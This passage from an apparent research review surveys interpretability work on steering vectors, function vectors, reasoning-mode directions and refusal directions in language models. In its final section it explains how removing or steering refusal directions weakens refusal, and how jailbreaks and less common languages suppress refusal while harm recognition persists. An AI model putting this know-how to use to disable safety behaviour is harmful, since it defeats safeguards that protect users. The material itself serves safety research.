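In the fine-tuned model, this edit reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the original instruct model, which had never trained on the task. There the edit reached 73%, well above the written instruction. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, the edit scored 0% on its own, but with ten solved examples in the prompt it did better than in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning helped the researchers find the direction, but it doesn't seem to have created it. They also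 found directions that worked similarly in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Some evidence also suggests that the models set this coordinate themselves. Across versions of Llama, the coordinate differed more between the two instructions in the versions that performed better, with a correlation of 0.908. One would expect this if the models used the coordinate to follow the instruction, although better models could also differ in other ways.

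High pair accuracy also indicates that the edit leaves many stored facts retrievable, since half of each pair requires recall. It is weaker evidence about other abilities. The models were generally better at following the prompt when they could copy the answer from it. To follow a prompt that states 5 = 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2, a model has to calculate (9 + 1)/2 = 5 rather than just copy. The coordinate may therefore select copying more reliably than reasoning from information in the prompt.

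### Why copying was easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a control vector without fine-tuning a model. For 27 kinds of facts, such as birthplaces and official languages, they collected relevant and irrelevant sentences that contained the same false answer. In the France example, a relevant sentence might be "London is the capital of France according to records", and an irrelevant one might be "London is known for its museums". This arbitration vector is the mean for the irrelevant sentences minus the mean for the relevant ones.

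Averaging over many facts should largely cancel the individual answers. Adding v should then make a false claim look like a passing mention and so push the model toward recall. Subtracting it should make a passing mention look like an answer to the question and so push the model toward copying. The table gives the results for Gemma2-2B on factual questions from the PopQA dataset.

| | Toward recall | Toward copying |
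|---|---|---|
| What the prompt does | States the false answer as fact | Mentions the false answer vaguely |
| Strength of the vector | +30 | −3 |
| Where the edit works | Only at the false answer | At the false answer, the subject or the last token |
| Most effective layer | 6 | 12 |
| Best rate of the intended answer | 66% | 34% |
| Effect on perplexity | Sharp increase | Little increase |

The intended answer appeared more often when Farahani and colleagues induced recall. They call copying "easier" because it took a weaker intervention, worked at more positions and did less harm to fluency.

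One likely reason is that copying requires less work. "London" is already in the prompt, so a little more attention to it may be enough. To answer "Paris", the model has to keep from copying "London" and also retrieve the right answer from its weights. When Farahani and colleagues added the vector at the false answer, attention to that token fell sharply, attention to the subject rose, and the memorized answer overtook the copied one. Adding the vector at the subject or the last token also reduced copying, but it didn't restore the memorized answer.

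So weakening one answer is not enough to make the model choose the other. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* found the same when a prompt redefined a word, for example by making "small" mean "big". Patching in activations from a version without the conflict restored nearly all of the new meaning's lost advantage. When one of these activations came from a different example, the familiar answer still lost support, but the new answer lost much more support than it did with the correct patch.

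The arbitration vector isn't a neutral switch if that means one that needs an equal push in each direction. But a control signal can be neutral even when the pathways it selects differ in strength, as in the Stroop model, and copying may be the stronger pathway here. The comparison between push strengths is also rough, because the vector differs from layer to layer. Thirty times the vector at layer 6 isn't necessarily ten times as large a push as three times the vector at layer 12.

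The experimental prompt may also have contributed to the asymmetry. It told the models to copy the answer from the context if one was present, so recalling a stored answer instead went against the instruction. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped the results.

The dependence on position is harder to reconcile with a switch, because a signal that selects between sources shouldn't have to act on the word "London" itself. A push of +30 at that token may just make the word hard for later layers to read, which would damage content rather than change control. The rise in perplexity fits that explanation.

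Minder's coordinate comes closer to a neutral switch. The settings of 6 and −6 act at the same layer and token, and pair accuracy is high only if both work. However, the researchers found the coordinate in a model they had trained to obey both instructions, and that training may have evened out the two directions.

### A direction that controls a choice may not be the one the model uses

Steering can't show that a model normally uses a direction, and patching doesn't always show it either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how a patch along a direction can mislead even when the patched value comes from a real run.

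Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records which source the instruction favors, but no later layer reads it. The second is always zero in ordinary use, though raising it would make later layers produce the answer from memory. The activation is (0, 0) in the "London" run and (2, 0) in the "Paris" run. Patching along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 changes the "London" run's coordinate along u from 0 to the "Paris" run's value of √2, which adds √2 × u = (1, 1) to the activation. The second coordinate rises to 1, a value that neither run produced, and the answer changes to "Paris". Copying the whole activation, (2, 0), would have left the answer as "London", because no later layer reads the first coordinate.

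Makelov and colleagues argue that this illusion is less likely in the residual stream, where Minder's coordinate lies, than inside an MLP. But Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a related problem in the residual stream. When they trained a direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible, patching only that direction often had a larger effect than patching the entire activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching everything shifts the evidence by 6 and patching one direction shifts it by 9, the rest of the activation must shift it by −3. Training can favor such a direction because patching it alone leaves out the part with the opposite effect. Minder and colleagues used the same kind of training objective, so the size of their coordinate's effect is not enough to show that the model uses it.

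In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) designed an experiment to separate control from use. They varied how authoritative a false claim sounded. In the France example, they would state that the capital is definitely London in one prompt and call this an unverified rumor in another. Their main experiment used claims about colors, such as "The grass is definitely purple." Before any intervention, Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt in 90% of high-authority cases and 14% of low-authority ones.

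The researchers computed their authority directions as the difference in means between high- and low-authority prompts. In all of these prompts the claim was true, so the prompt and the model's memory supported the same answer, and the difference couldn't reflect which source determined it. The researchers also didn't train the directions to change answers.

Steering along this direction strongly affected whether the model followed the prompt. Adding four times the difference to low-authority prompts raised the rate of following the prompt from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from high-authority prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. In 76% of examples, the answer in the prompt gained more than any of the other eleven colors, so the vector didn't simply favor one color.

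Shih and colleagues then tested whether the direction's natural values had a similar effect. They took pairs of conflicting prompts that differed only in authority and exchanged their coordinates along the direction, repeating the exchange at eight layers. Their measure adds the effects of the two exchanges and divides by the natural gap:

gap closure = [(low after exchange − low before) + (high before − high after exchange)] / (high before − low before)

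For example, suppose the exchanges moved the rates from 14% to 40% and from 90% to 64%. The gap closure would be (26 + 26)/76, or 68%, but each exchange would have covered only 34% of the gap. Because the formula adds two effects, a direction that fully explained the influence of authority would score 200%. The table therefore also gives the average effect of one exchange.

| Model | Gap closure | Average effect of one exchange, as a share of the gap |
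|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 15% |

Exchanges along random directions had almost no effect, so the models seem to use the authority directions. But these directions account for at most a third of authority's influence. Steering alone would have suggested a much larger role, because it could almost completely reverse Qwen's choices.

Adding three more directions raised the average effect in Qwen from 33% to 84% of the gap on new color questions. But when the researchers shuffled the authority labels and repeated the procedure 99 times, the resulting directions did at least as well in 66 cases. Directions that strongly affect the choice of source may therefore have no specific connection to authority.

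The directions also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, directions from the color task closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for directions from the materials task. The values transferred much better. Inserting values from color prompts along the materials directions closed 68% of the gap, and using just the average high or low value worked about as well. The model seems to use a similar scale for authority in both tasks but to read it along different directions. This is evidence against a single authority switch for all tasks, although a shared nonlinear mechanism could produce the same result.

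A further test used facts about countries and US states. The direction found with one set separated high from low authority almost perfectly in the other, but exchanging values along it at any one layer barely changed which source the model chose. Single-layer exchanges had also been weaker in the color task, so the model might still use this information across several layers.

These experiments raise the standard of evidence for claims about how an unedited model chooses, but they don't refute the earlier findings, because none of them tested Minder's coordinate or the arbitration vector. The evidence for Minder's coordinate partly meets that standard, because the coordinate's natural values differ with the instruction and swapping them changes the answer. But the researchers selected the direction for its ability to change answers. A stronger test would leave the written instruction in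 place and hold the coordinate constant. If the model still answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context, the instruction must also affect the answer through something other than the coordinate.

The evidence that models use the arbitration vector is weaker. Adding it at a strength of 1 shifts an activation by the average natural difference between relevant and irrelevant sentences. Farahani and colleagues found that strengths of 1 and −1 were too weak to change the models' behavior. An edit at one layer may miss information that other layers also carry, but reliable recall required a shift thirty times as large as the natural difference.

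## Selecting a task and timing a reasoning step

A model choosing between its prompt and its memory has only two options, but most inputs allow many more. Given "hot", a model could produce its opposite, a synonym or its French translation. A prompt can indicate which task to do without naming it. After "big: small, early: late, hot:", a capable model answers "cold". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. If transformers have control signals, one of them should represent the task "give the opposite" without representing the answer "cold".

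### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such a signal in the outputs of attention heads. They ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on many antonym prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. They shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "big" might be paired with "late" and the examples no longer showed a consistent task. While running the model on these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its antonym average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. If it rose from 5% to 15%, the head's effect would be 10 percentage points.

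After repeating this for many tasks, the researchers kept the 10 heads with the largest average effect, out of 448. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

v(t) = Σₕ (mean output of head h on prompts for task t)

The heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs change with the task. If there were only two heads, with averages of (1, 0) and (0.5, 2) on antonym prompts, the antonym vector would be the sum of these, (1.5, 2).

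Todd and colleagues then gave GPT-J a single word with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream at layer 9. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the same procedure raised it from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words the models handled correctly when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x, it gave an antonym 68% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

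The same vector produces "cold" after "hot" and "late" after "early", so it can't contain the answer. Its effect drops sharply when the researchers add it in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to use it to compute something. Both results fit the definition of a control signal. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) obtained working function vectors without searching by patching, using the difference between a head's output on a task and the output its average behavior predicts.

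Some function vectors can be combined. Suppose the input is "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and the task is to name the capital of the last country. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this task from three others:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

This vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when GPT-J was given ten examples of the task. Choosing an item and transforming it therefore seem to be partly separate operations. The same vector arithmetic failed for the antonym of the last word, with 7% accuracy compared with 25% from examples.

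### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a transcoder that spans several layers to find features that describe the model's computation, then sorted the important features into three groups. The groups represented the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (the word "small") and the language. They then replaced each group while leaving the other two alone.

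| Group replaced | Change | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Opposite to synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "Small" to "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | One language to another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The replacement features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence of separation by causal effect, because changing the operation did not affect the model's use of the operand or the language, and changing the operand did not affect the operation.

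The separation still has limits. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their natural strength to change the operation, and the answer switched only at about four times natural strength. An effect at that strength may not reflect how the model normally chooses, and the same is true of the large push that recall required in Farahani's experiments. English also seems to be the default language, because the features that favor words for "large" act more directly on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

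The antonym features also appear to act partly by changing which positions attention heads attend to. That would be control through the QK circuit, but the tracing method doesn't explain attention patterns, so the researchers could only infer this effect.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar language swap in other models, using a small set of features in the final layers. The Anthropic researchers made their edit in the first few layers. Language may therefore be editable both in early layers, where a model detects it, and in late layers, where the model puts its answer into words.

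### What else a function vector carries

A function vector may still favor particular answers. Todd and colleagues checked this by converting the vectors directly into token scores, as the model does with its final residual stream. The vector for capitals gave high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for past tenses gave high scores to past-tense verbs. Similarly, the bias in Dunbar's picture-naming experiment favored the five animals in the set without selecting one.

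To find out how much this bias explains, the researchers built new vectors that matched the originals only in how strongly they promoted the originals' top 100 tokens. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%, so the bias toward certain words explains almost none of the effect. For capitals, accuracy fell only from 83% to 58%. A general push toward city names may explain much of the effect for capitals, with the country in the prompt determining which city the model outputs.

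Function vectors also depend on the format of the examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

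One prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B examples of English antonyms, then examples of translation into French, and ended with "salty". The model gave the French translation a higher probability than "sweet", which had only 2%. The antonym vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions instead raised "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for "sweet", by 31 and 27 points. The vector from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

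The French vector could still be a control signal, since it selects an operation and a language, and the word in the prompt determines the answer. But it combines both settings, so using it to change the operation would also change the language. The multiple-choice vector is further from pure control because part of it specifies an output. That output is an opening bracket, which is the right start to a multiple-choice answer whatever the word is.

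Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in any format. Summing these heads' outputs gave "concept vectors", which raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three formats. The concept vectors usually had weaker effects, though, and did very little when the prompt contained no examples. So the models represent the relation more abstractly, but the heads that do this best are mostly different from the ones with the largest effect on the answer, with at most four in common among the top 20 of each kind.

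### Heads that oppose the right answer

Some heads that respond to a task work against performing it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three small Pythia models on prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". Here the label is A when the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the right answer is A. Wang identified heads that were sensitive to the labels and sorted them by their direct effect on the answer into "writers", which supported the right label, and "cancellers", which suppressed it.

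Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two families of rules and all three models. In the smallest model, on one family, removing the writers lowered the evidence for the right label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it almost unchanged, so ablating only the whole group would have hidden both effects.

Wang then tested whether the suppression depended on the content the heads attended to. For the strongest canceller in each setting, Wang kept the attention weights fixed and swapped the content between positions. This removed 52 to 83% of the head's direct suppression of the right label. The suppression therefore came largely from combining particular attention weights with particular content, so editing the head would change how the model handles that content as well as which answer it favors.

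The heads' roles also changed with the task. One group of heads suppressed the correct label on one family of rules but supported the correct word when the same model gave antonyms. Removing the group lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56.

These results may not apply to the heads that Todd and colleagues found. Wang selected heads mainly by what they send straight to the output, whereas a function vector seems to work through later layers. Selecting heads this way favors those that write answers over those that pass on a task. The models were also bad at the rules, choosing the correct label out of two only 55 to 61% of the time. Fewer heads might work against the right answer in a model that applied the rules well.

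### Task signals that come and go

In Miller and Cohen's theory, the prefrontal cortex keeps a goal active for as long as the task lasts. In three Gemma 3 models, by contrast, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that the activation at the colon just before the answer was usually enough to make the model perform the task, while activations at other punctuation and formatting tokens almost never were. They tested this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* by copying the whole activation at one token of a prompt with examples into a prompt without any.

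Yet a probe could identify the task nearly perfectly at all of these tokens. The information was present throughout but could start the task only just before the model had to answer. A monitor that relied on the probe would therefore report an active task at many tokens where the information could not yet drive behavior.

When a prompt called for several different operations in a row, the copied activation typically supported only the first. The models formed signals for later operations at the commas before the corresponding answers. A transformer may not need to hold a goal the way a brain does, because it can attend to the examples again when needed. A single intervention at the start may therefore not be enough to steer a model through a long task.

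Two tasks that involved counting items in a list transferred poorly, even though the models improved at them with more examples. The models may spread their representation of these tasks over several tokens or layers, in which case copying one activation at one layer would not capture it.

The signal also depends on how the user specifies the task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues built function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and compared them with vectors built from examples. Seven of the 20 most important heads were the same for both kinds of prompt in Llama-3.2-3B, and only four were the same in Llama-3.1-8B.

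Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention rather than extra information. Even so, the small overlap makes it unlikely that a single mechanism selects the task. An edit that blocked a task when users gave examples might not block it when they asked for the task directly.

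### What to do and when to do it

Solving a hard problem takes a sequence of operations, such as setting a subgoal, calculating and checking the result. Reasoning models write out these steps before they answer. Developers make them by training a base model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to reward. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger teacher model. Either method could teach the model new operations or teach it when to use operations it already has.

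In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart by rebuilding the difference between the two models from simple parts. They first collected reasoning text from each reasoning model, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on the averages. The features served as categories of reasoning step, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result.

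They then trained one steering vector per category in the base model. They fed the reasoning model's text to the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. The reasoning model's activation at each of these tokens determined the token's category. Training adjusted that category's vector, and a small network that set its strength, until the base model was more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.

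Finally, they combined the parts into a hybrid that writes one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the most active category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream, and the base model produces the token.

The vectors supply the "what", and the classifier and the disagreements supply the "when". The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

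recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table compares three reasoning models built from the base model Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. The last column gives recovery on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Tokens steered | Recovery, MATH500 | Recovery, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
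| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 12% | 60% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 23% | 15% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 23% | 14% | 29% |

Across three sets of math problems, recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, although the hybrids steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% recovery for models trained by imitation, which matches the average for the four distilled models and QwQ together. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

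Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations that the base model already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does on its own, whereas a distillation teacher may reason in ways the student never would. If the conclusion is right, reinforcement learning comes close to separation by training, because it changes when the model uses its operations much more than it changes the operations themselves.

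All three reasoning models at 32 billion weights started from the same base and reached similar scores, so a difference in the gap doesn't explain the contrast between them. But low recovery could also mean that the method found poor vectors for the distilled models, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. A teacher's style may add to the problem. If a distilled model phrases ordinary sentences differently from its base, many disagreements between the two will be about wording, and a vector trained on them will capture wording as well as reasoning. The higher share of steered tokens in the distilled models fits this explanation, but it also fits the theory that they learned new operations.

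### Does the timing signal contain answers?

The hybrid includes a reasoning model that is much better at math than the base model. At every token, the reasoning model makes its own prediction from the problem and the solution so far. If the base model is about to write "220" and the reasoning model predicts "260", then 220 is probably wrong. If there were only two possible answers, this disagreement would be enough to identify the right one. The timing of a reasoning step may therefore carry some of the content that the base model was supposed to supply.

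The vectors also don't represent only operations, because training fitted them to the reasoning model's next tokens. A vector could partly encode words that often begin a certain kind of step.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that a handful of vectors, used on a small share of tokens, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers directly. This is too strong as a strict limit. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the hybrid steers 60 of them, choosing among 15 categories each time. The choices could carry up to 60 × log₂ 15 ≈ 234 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. A more convincing argument is that the base model would have to decode the answer from the steering, and 15 general-purpose vectors are poorly suited to encoding a specific number such as 260.

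In a control experiment, the hybrid steered at the points where the base model and a better model really disagreed, but with a randomly chosen category. Recovery fell from about 77% to between 20 and 28%, so finding those points is not enough without choosing the right category. Recovery fell below zero when random vectors replaced the trained ones. When the hybrid steered at random positions, recovery fell to −8% in a model with 1.5 billion weights but only to 28% in one with 32 billion, so precise timing may matter less in larger models.

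The distilled models also help test whether disagreements leak answers. R1-Distill-32B is at least as good at these problems as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and its hybrid used it about twice as often, yet recovered far less. If disagreements leaked answers in a form that any base model could use, this hybrid should have done well too. However, a leak might help only when the vectors are good enough to use it. A stricter test would train the classifier to choose the timing from the base model's activations alone. If recovery stayed high, the timing could not depend on a solution worked out by the reasoning model.

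Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, avoided the problem by using only one model at a time. They studied three models, each with two modes, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. They computed the difference in mean activations between reasoning mode and direct mode, then added it at every token in direct mode. This closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes on competition problems.

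Because the vector is the same for every token and every problem, it can't carry the answer to any problem or the timing of individual steps. The models had already learned to reason, so their own weights could supply the timing once the vector had moved them toward the reasoning mode. The vector is therefore a good candidate for a signal that controls whether a model reasons, but not which step it takes next.

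*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) concludes that the ordinary switch to direct mode only partly suppresses reasoning in hybrid models. It reports that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem in direct mode on one competition, compared with 11,394 in reasoning mode.

Training can shift the same signal unintentionally. Liu and Honavar trained models further in direct mode only, then subtracted the shift that training had caused along the reasoning direction. In nine trained versions that had improved, this removed between 42 and 79% of the gain in accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement in direct answering therefore depended on a shift toward a mode the model already had. The subtraction also made the text more repetitive, which may account for some of the loss. But general damage can't easily explain why reversing the shift raised accuracy in two versions that training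 had pushed away from reasoning.

### The same signal in two models

A control signal has an effect only if something responds to it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this with backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. A model backtracks when it abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The paper studied Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

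The researchers fed the same reasoning text to both models. In each model, they averaged the activations at positions roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking step, then subtracted the average over the text as a whole. The two resulting vectors had a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated vectors in a space this large would be near 0. A little over half of each vector's squared length (0.74² ≈ 0.55) therefore lies along the other. The base model already had much of the representation, although it had never learned to backtrack.

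When Ward and colleagues added either vector to the reasoning model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but the base model didn't backtrack at all with either one. The base model's vector also didn't directly make the word "Wait" more likely, so it seems to represent something more abstract that comes before the decision to backtrack.

The effect of a signal therefore depends on how later components respond to it. In the network that Mante and colleagues trained on colored dots, color evidence likewise affected the choice only when the circuit accumulated evidence along a matching direction. Here, further training may have changed a later component's weights so that it responds to a signal that previously did not affect it. A monitor that measured only the signal would give the same reading in both models.

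This helps explain why Venhoff's method failed on the same pair of models, where recovery was between −6% and 1%. Distillation may have built a new response to an old signal, and steering the base model can't supply a response it lacks. But the old signal only partly explains backtracking. It was also active in many places where the reasoning model didn't backtrack, and was sometimes absent where it did. Ward and colleagues suggest that several such signals act together, but they tested only one reasoning model.

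Other signals do transfer to base models. Davidson and colleagues took function vectors for instructions from instruction-tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. Three of the base models became substantially more accurate, nearly matching the instruction-tuned versions, while the Llama-3.2 base models gained little or got slightly worse. The three that improved must already have had components that could respond to the vectors. They may have developed these components for learning tasks from examples, which base models can already do.

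## Refusal: from recognizing harm to declining

The base model that Ward and colleagues studied already had part of the signal for backtracking, but the signal had an effect only after further training. Refusal seems to develop similarly. A model learns from ordinary text which requests are dangerous, and safety training later teaches it to decline them.

### One direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues argue that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer and at each formatting token between the request and the reply, and kept the difference vector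 that affected refusal most and other behavior least. Adding this vector at one layer made the models decline harmless instructions they normally follow, and weakening activity along it made them refuse less.

The vector comes from comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones. Because chat models decline nearly all of the harmful ones, the vector could represent recognition of harm, the decision to decline, or both. When the vector made Gemma 7B decline the question about yoga, the refusal included the reason that yoga "can be dangerous". The vector may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or the model may have learned to include such reasons in refusals.

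In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They found directions by training instead of averaging, favoring those that strongly affected refusal and penalizing those that changed ordinary answers. They then trained sets of perpendicular directions so that every positive combination would also control refusal. These combinations form a cone. For example, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the edges of a cone, (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it and must also control refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

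Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Suppose the residual stream has coordinates (r, v), and a later MLP adds half of r to v. Raising r by 4 then raises v by 2. Wollschläger and colleagues observed such interactions between perpendicular refusal directions, so they proposed a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed an approximate version of this test. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several of them together affected refusal more than intervening on one.

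This shows that someone can control refusal through several directions, but not how many the model normally uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that training a direction to change the output can find one that has a strong effect but plays little role in ordinary processing. The researchers who found the several refusal directions also showed that text can change activity along one of their independent directions, but they used prompts they had optimized to do so.

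The choice of direction to remove also affects how much else changes. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. The remaining drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because the test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where declining to endorse a claim can be the right answer.

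Different directions may also affect how a model declines. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared dangerous requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Gemma-2-9B-IT declined both but gave different reasons. Linear classifiers that separated each kind of prompt from neutral questions produced two directions about 75° apart. The classifiers alone are weak evidence, because the researchers fitted them to ten prompts of each kind in 3,584 dimensions, where a classifier can separate almost any two groups that small.

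Steering provides stronger evidence. The researchers added the average difference between dangerous and neutral prompts while the model answered questions about itself. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but the frequency of words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the frequency was at most 2.2. The opposite experiment had a much smaller effect, raising the frequency of phrases such as "language model" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens in refusals of dangerous requests.

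When Khindkar and Povarova strengthened sparse autoencoder features associated with dangerous requests, the model declined 8 of 50 ordinary questions. It called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". A direction related to refusal can therefore influence both the choice to decline and the stated reason. In this respect it resembles the function vector for capitals, which partly promoted particular words, more than the uniform control input in the Stroop model.

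### Recognizing harm without declining

Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a separate harmfulness direction. *HARC* (2026), a later study of the same question, explains that Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, whereas the refusal direction comes from the formatting tokens that follow it. *HARC* also found that the two directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and saw a similar structure in five model families.

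The separation between recognizing harm and refusing shows up in two kinds of mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal weakened while the harmfulness signal remained. They also found the reverse, where a model refused a request that its internal state represented as harmless. These two mistakes are hard to explain together if refusal is simply the harmfulness signal passing a threshold.

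The result of the cake experiment depended partly on how the researchers asked about harm. They told the model to answer either "No" or "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues later said that without this instruction, adding the refusal direction can make the model ignore the question and decline, but the model may also still reply with something like "No".

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used this distinction to investigate why models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a less common language. They studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, in English and five Indian languages. In a middle layer, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same in every language, with cosines of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. This suggests the model recognized harm in all six languages.

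The researchers then computed a separate refusal direction from cases where the model had declined or complied. Its cosine with the harm direction was at most 0.10 at every layer when they combined the languages, and between 0.04 and 0.15 in individual languages at the middle layer. The difference between refusing and complying had a length of 13.7 in the middle layer and 81.7 in the late layers.

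Harm can affect refusal even when the cosine between their directions is near zero. When the researchers added the harm direction in a middle layer at every step of the reply, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. Later layers must therefore convert activity along one direction into activity along another, like the MLP that adds half of r to v. Adding the late refusal direction changed at most one of five replies. This test was very small, but it suggests that the direction that best distinguishes refusals from other replies may not be the best one to intervene on.

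The language gap may arise during this conversion. The experts whose use best tracked harm overlapped between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the network, but hardly at all in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan offer this as a possible explanation but didn't test whether making the languages share experts would close the gap.

### How much moral knowledge refusal depends on

To recognize harm, a model might draw on everything it has learned about right and wrong, or only on a narrow cue. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this most directly in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from many stages of training.

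Directions that separated moral from neutral text formed early and had almost stopped changing by the end of pretraining, when the model had learned only to predict text. Training on example conversations then rotated them by about 40°, and later training hardly moved them. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, about twice the value expected by chance. Safety training therefore seems to have created most of the refusal direction.

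To find out what this new direction depended on, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgments. Patching activations from one request into the other changed the activity along two directions, one for moral judgment and one for refusal. The experiment then limited the patch to a few moral directions at a time:

share reproduced = effect of the limited patch / effect of the full patch

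| Moral directions patched | Share of the effect on judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

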